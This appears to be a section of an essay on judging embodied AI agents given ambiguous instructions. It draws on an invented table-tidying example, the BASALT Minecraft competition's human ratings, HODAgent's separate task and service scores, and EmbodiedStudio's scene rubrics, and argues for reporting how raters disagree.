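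Success can also depend on what people say after the original instruction. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that a user told to find a person in black and wave to him. As the robot came closer, the man said "Stop approaching me!" About a second and a half later, while still processing this, the robot began another 30-centimetre movement. It then stopped and never waved. The robot failed the original instruction, but given the whole conversation it did the right thing slightly late.

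The Playroom evaluations mostly leave out this kind of exchange. In 2020 the team divided interactions into questions, instructions, play and dialogue, but studied only questions and instructions. The setters in the Standardised Test Suite are recorded, so they can't answer a question such as "the keyboard or the aeroplane?" The suite can therefore include ambiguous instructions but can't reward an agent for asking what they mean, which is the most sensible response.

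### Three people and a table to tidy

In an invented example, the instruction is "tidy the table", and the table holds three books, two used mugs and a half-finished jigsaw. Ana thinks a tidy table is an empty one. Ben wants everything in order but nobody's work disturbed. Cleo wants the books on the shelf and the mugs in the kitchen, and doesn't mind whether the jigsaw stays out or goes back in its box.

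| What the solver does | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks the books, lines up the mugs, leaves the jigsaw | failure | success | failure | failure |
| Piles everything on the sofa | success | failure | failure | failure |
| Shelves the books, takes the mugs to the kitchen, leaves the jigsaw | failure | success | success | success |
| Does the same but boxes the jigsaw | success | failure | success | success |

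All three watched carefully, and each applied a reasonable standard consistently. Showing them the recordings again would change nothing.

Suppose that 40% of people share Ana's standard, 35% share Ben's and 25% share Cleo's. The solver who puts away the books and mugs but leaves the jigsaw would satisfy 60% of them. Larger panels would judge that attempt as follows.

| Raters | 95% margin of error on the 60% | Chance that the majority label is "success" | Chance that two raters disagree |
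|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 points | 68% | 48% |
| 25 | 19 points | 85% | 48% |
| 101 | 10 points | 98% | 48% |

With 101 raters, the label is nearly certain and the team knows fairly precisely how people are divided, but adding raters hasn't made them any less divided. Five votes can remove most independent mistakes because the raters are trying to answer the same question, but Ana and Ben are answering different questions.

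The majority labels also match Cleo's verdicts on all four attempts, although only a quarter of people share her standard. An agent trained on those labels would learn that boxing the jigsaw is as good as leaving it out. Three-quarters of people would disagree, but they would be split over which is better.

### BASALT

In the MineRL BASALT competition, held in 2021 and 2022, teams built agents for four tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen and building a village house. None of the tasks had a programmed goal, and the organizers avoided asking whether an agent had succeeded.

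*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2022 instructions. The agent had to "build a beautiful waterfall", then move to a good spot and end the episode so that its last view served as a "scenic picture". Code can check whether an agent has poured out water, but not whether the result is beautiful. A new house had to be "in the style of the village", though the organisers preferred slight deviations to an exact copy.

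Judging only the final picture would not work either. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes a baseline agent, trained by imitation, that learned to go near waterfalls but usually didn't make any. Its final picture might show a natural waterfall rather than one it made.

The organisers recorded every agent in the same set of worlds and recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each rater watched two agents attempt the same task, chose the better one or called a draw, and explained the choice in writing. The rater then answered questions specific to the task. At least one was about a concrete achievement, such as whether each player had found a cave, and several were comparisons, such as which player seemed more human.

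Raters needed at least 10,000 accepted jobs on the site, an acceptance rate above 99%, and a pass in a questionnaire on basic Minecraft knowledge. Meeting these requirements shows that raters are diligent and somewhat familiar with the game, but not that their judgments are accurate. The organisers also read the explanations and removed 417 low-quality answers, about 12% of the total. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published the remaining 3,049 comparisons in *BEDD*. 65 people spent 273 hours making them, a little over five minutes per comparison.

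A rating system called TrueSkill turned the choices into scores. It gives each agent an estimated skill and a measure of uncertainty, and adjusts both after every comparison. The organisers then rescaled the scores so that the average was zero.

| Player | Average score over the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Two expert humans | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.73 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.32 |
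| Agent acting at random | −1.35 |

The experts were two of the authors of *BEDD*, and their scores are the main evidence of their skill.

The competition report gives no rate of agreement between raters. It does list how often they called a draw: 28% of the time for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% for both pens and houses. But a draw is one person's opinion that two attempts are equally good, so the draw rate does not measure agreement. In 2021 the draw rate was 80%. Better agents may explain the fall, but the organisers had also switched from a small group of contractors to Mechanical Turk, and the new raters may have been more willing to pick a winner.

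Agreement would have been hard to measure from these data anyway. The 17 players form 136 pairs. With four tasks and ten worlds per task, there are 5,440 possible pairings of recordings, even counting only those from the same world, so most pairings had at most one rater. The support for the results comes instead from the ranking, which put people first and the random agent last. Milani and colleagues also suggest checking that the random agent does badly on every question except the one about which player did the least harm.

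Answers to the extra questions showed that GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as people did but chose poor locations and took poor pictures. If raters had judged only whether it made a waterfall, it would have scored close to the human players. The agent was also reasonably good at reaching places likely to have caves but often failed to find the caves, which suggests that its cave detector was at fault.

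As with the side-by-side comparisons of robots, the scores do not show whether anyone succeeded, because the best of several bad houses would still come first. Comparing pairs also does not remove differences in taste, because one rater may prefer the taller waterfall and another the better picture.

### Scoring the task and the service separately

Chen and colleagues tested HODAgent, the program that controlled the robot in the waving episode, in a larger set of 164 simulated episodes. A language model played the user and chose each message according to what had happened so far, so the robot could have a conversation, which isn't possible with a recorded setter. The user typically asked the robot to lead the way to two or three places and then summarise the route.

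Each episode received two verdicts. A programmed check decided whether the robot had visited the right places in the right order and given the required final response. A language model judged the quality of service, including whether the robot's replies were clear, factually grounded and suited to the user. Each simulated user had one of four personalities, so step-by-step guidance might please a novice but not someone in a hurry. The judge had a description of the user to work from, which is rarely available for real users.

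In one episode, the user told the robot to stop on its way to an entrance and wait. A simpler program called ReAct continued to the entrance and only then confirmed that it had stopped. It received a pass for the task but not for the service. For one of the two language models tested, the published percentages correspond to these numbers of episodes.

| Program | Passed both | Task only | Service only | Neither |
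|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 123 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| HODAgent | 139 | 12 | 11 | 2 |

On the task alone, HODAgent leads by 151 episodes to 143, or about five percentage points. When an episode must pass both the task and service verdicts, the lead doubles to almost ten points. Much of its advantage therefore depends on the service judge, which nobody has validated against people, though Chen and colleagues list this as future work. The judge model, qwen3.7-plus, also simulated the user, so it may have scored replies higher when they matched its own style.

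Even the programmed check depended partly on wording. In another episode, ReAct led the user to a sofa and described itself as "near" the sofa. The required answer was "at", so this counted against ReAct. ReAct also never gave a final response.

### A rubric for a reading area

EmbodiedStudio turns a written request into a simulated scene and a rubric, here a program that scores a robot's attempt. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *A Task-Driven Simulation Generation Platform for Embodied Learning and Evaluation*, tested it on 50 requests. One of them, "Restore a living-room reading area", sets as vague a standard as "tidy the table".

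For this request, the scene-quality scores apply to the room before any robot starts work. For one of these scores, the request is divided into clauses about the objects and their arrangement. The scene gets one point for each clause it meets, half a point if it only partly meets the clause or the arrangement is ambiguous, and nothing if it fails.

Suppose the clauses ask for an armchair, a lamp beside it, a bookshelf and some misplaced books. If the lamp stands halfway between the armchair and a sofa, the scene scores 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. It would get the same score if the lamp were clearly beside the armchair but only some of the books were there. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a room that clearly lacks something from one that people might interpret differently, although adding books would fix only the first.

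The language model gpt-6.1-sol both generated the scenes and gave these scores. Zhao and Yang checked for bias with another model, Gemini 4 Neon, rather than with people. On ten requests, which did not include the reading area, the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.96 for matching the request but only 0.65 for visual quality, where the standard is vaguer. Even the 0.96 correlation shows only that the two models' scores agree, and most people might disagree with both.

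A separate study tested EmbodiedStudio's rubrics for judging a robot's attempt, but only on 20 tabletop tasks such as stacking bowls. The rubrics accepted none of the 79 failures on which they gave a verdict, but rejected 14 of 40 successes. Half of those rejections came from strict limits on how much an object could move after the robot let go. For example, a mug could fail because it was still swinging slightly on its hook. The study checked the rubrics' verdicts against physical measurements, which can show whether a mug is on a hook but not whether a reading area looks restored.

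### What each remedy loses

The jigsaw example shows what researchers would gain and lose from five ways of dealing with an unclear instruction.

| Remedy | Applied to "tidy the table" | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the instruction | "Shelve the books, take the mugs to the kitchen and leave the jigsaw" | The chance to test whether the agent can work out what "tidy" means |
| Ask the person who gave it | The table's owner says whether this is what they wanted | A verdict that others can check |
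| Split it into checkable parts | Separate answers for the books, mugs and jigsaw | Anything missing from the list, and an agreed way to weigh the parts |
| Compare pairs | Raters choose the better of two attempts | Whether either table is tidy |
| Report the spread of verdicts | "60% of people would call this tidy" | A single label, and the savings from using one rater |

Clarifying the instruction works best when researchers are testing something else, such as whether a robot can carry a mug without dropping it. In the Playroom, it would have defeated the purpose, because the team wanted setters to improvise with nuance and ambiguity that nobody could program in advance.

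Asking the setter is the obvious remedy for the keyboard episode. For "tidy the table", the setter's answer settles what one owner wanted, but judging the solver by it can be unfair. An owner who never mentioned the jigsaw may be annoyed to find it in its box, and failing the solver for that would partly measure its luck. It would be fairer to let the solver ask first, then judge how it acts on the answer.

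Splitting the task makes each answer easier to check, as it does with robots' sub-goals. Ana and Ben would agree that the jigsaw is still on the table, but they would disagree again about whether that matters.

Comparing pairs of results works well for instructions that nearly any result would satisfy, but where some results are clearly better. It helps less with the jigsaw, where 40% of people would prefer to have it boxed, 35% would prefer to have it left out, and 25% would call it a draw.

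### Disagreement as information

A researcher who reports the spread of judgments treats disagreement as a result. If 40% of people reject a table with the jigsaw still on it and 35% reject one with the jigsaw removed, a developer learns that a household robot should ask before touching the jigsaw. A developer who saw only the majority label would miss this, because the label is "success" in both cases.

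But disagreement is useful in this way only if it comes from different standards rather than carelessness. Written explanations like BASALT's, which averaged 37 words, may help distinguish the two. Ana might write "the jigsaw is still there", which shows that she saw it and applied her standard. But if she writes "the mugs are still there" when they are in the kitchen, she made a mistake, and her vote should not count as a minority view.

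The main objection is that a benchmark has to rank agents, so somebody must turn the votes into a decision. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* relies on human judgement partly so that research can progress "without interminable Socratic debate about the meaning of 'good'". The objection is fair, because a team choosing between two versions of an agent needs an answer, even a rough one.

The rule for combining task scores can decide the winner, though. *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the team KAIROS came first with an average score of 0.67, ahead of obsidian with 0.61. Obsidian scored higher on three of the four tasks, but KAIROS won because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task. Ranking the two teams by the number of tasks on which each scored higher would have reversed their order.

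Benchmark organisers can use a decision rule and still publish the votes, if they fix the rule before they see any results. They might count an episode as a success or failure only if at least 80% of raters agree, and report the rest as contested. With a large enough panel, all four attempts at tidying the table would be contested, and the instruction would add nothing to any agent's score. Dropping the instruction would make the ranking cleaner, but the benchmark would no longer test whether an agent can find out what a user wants.
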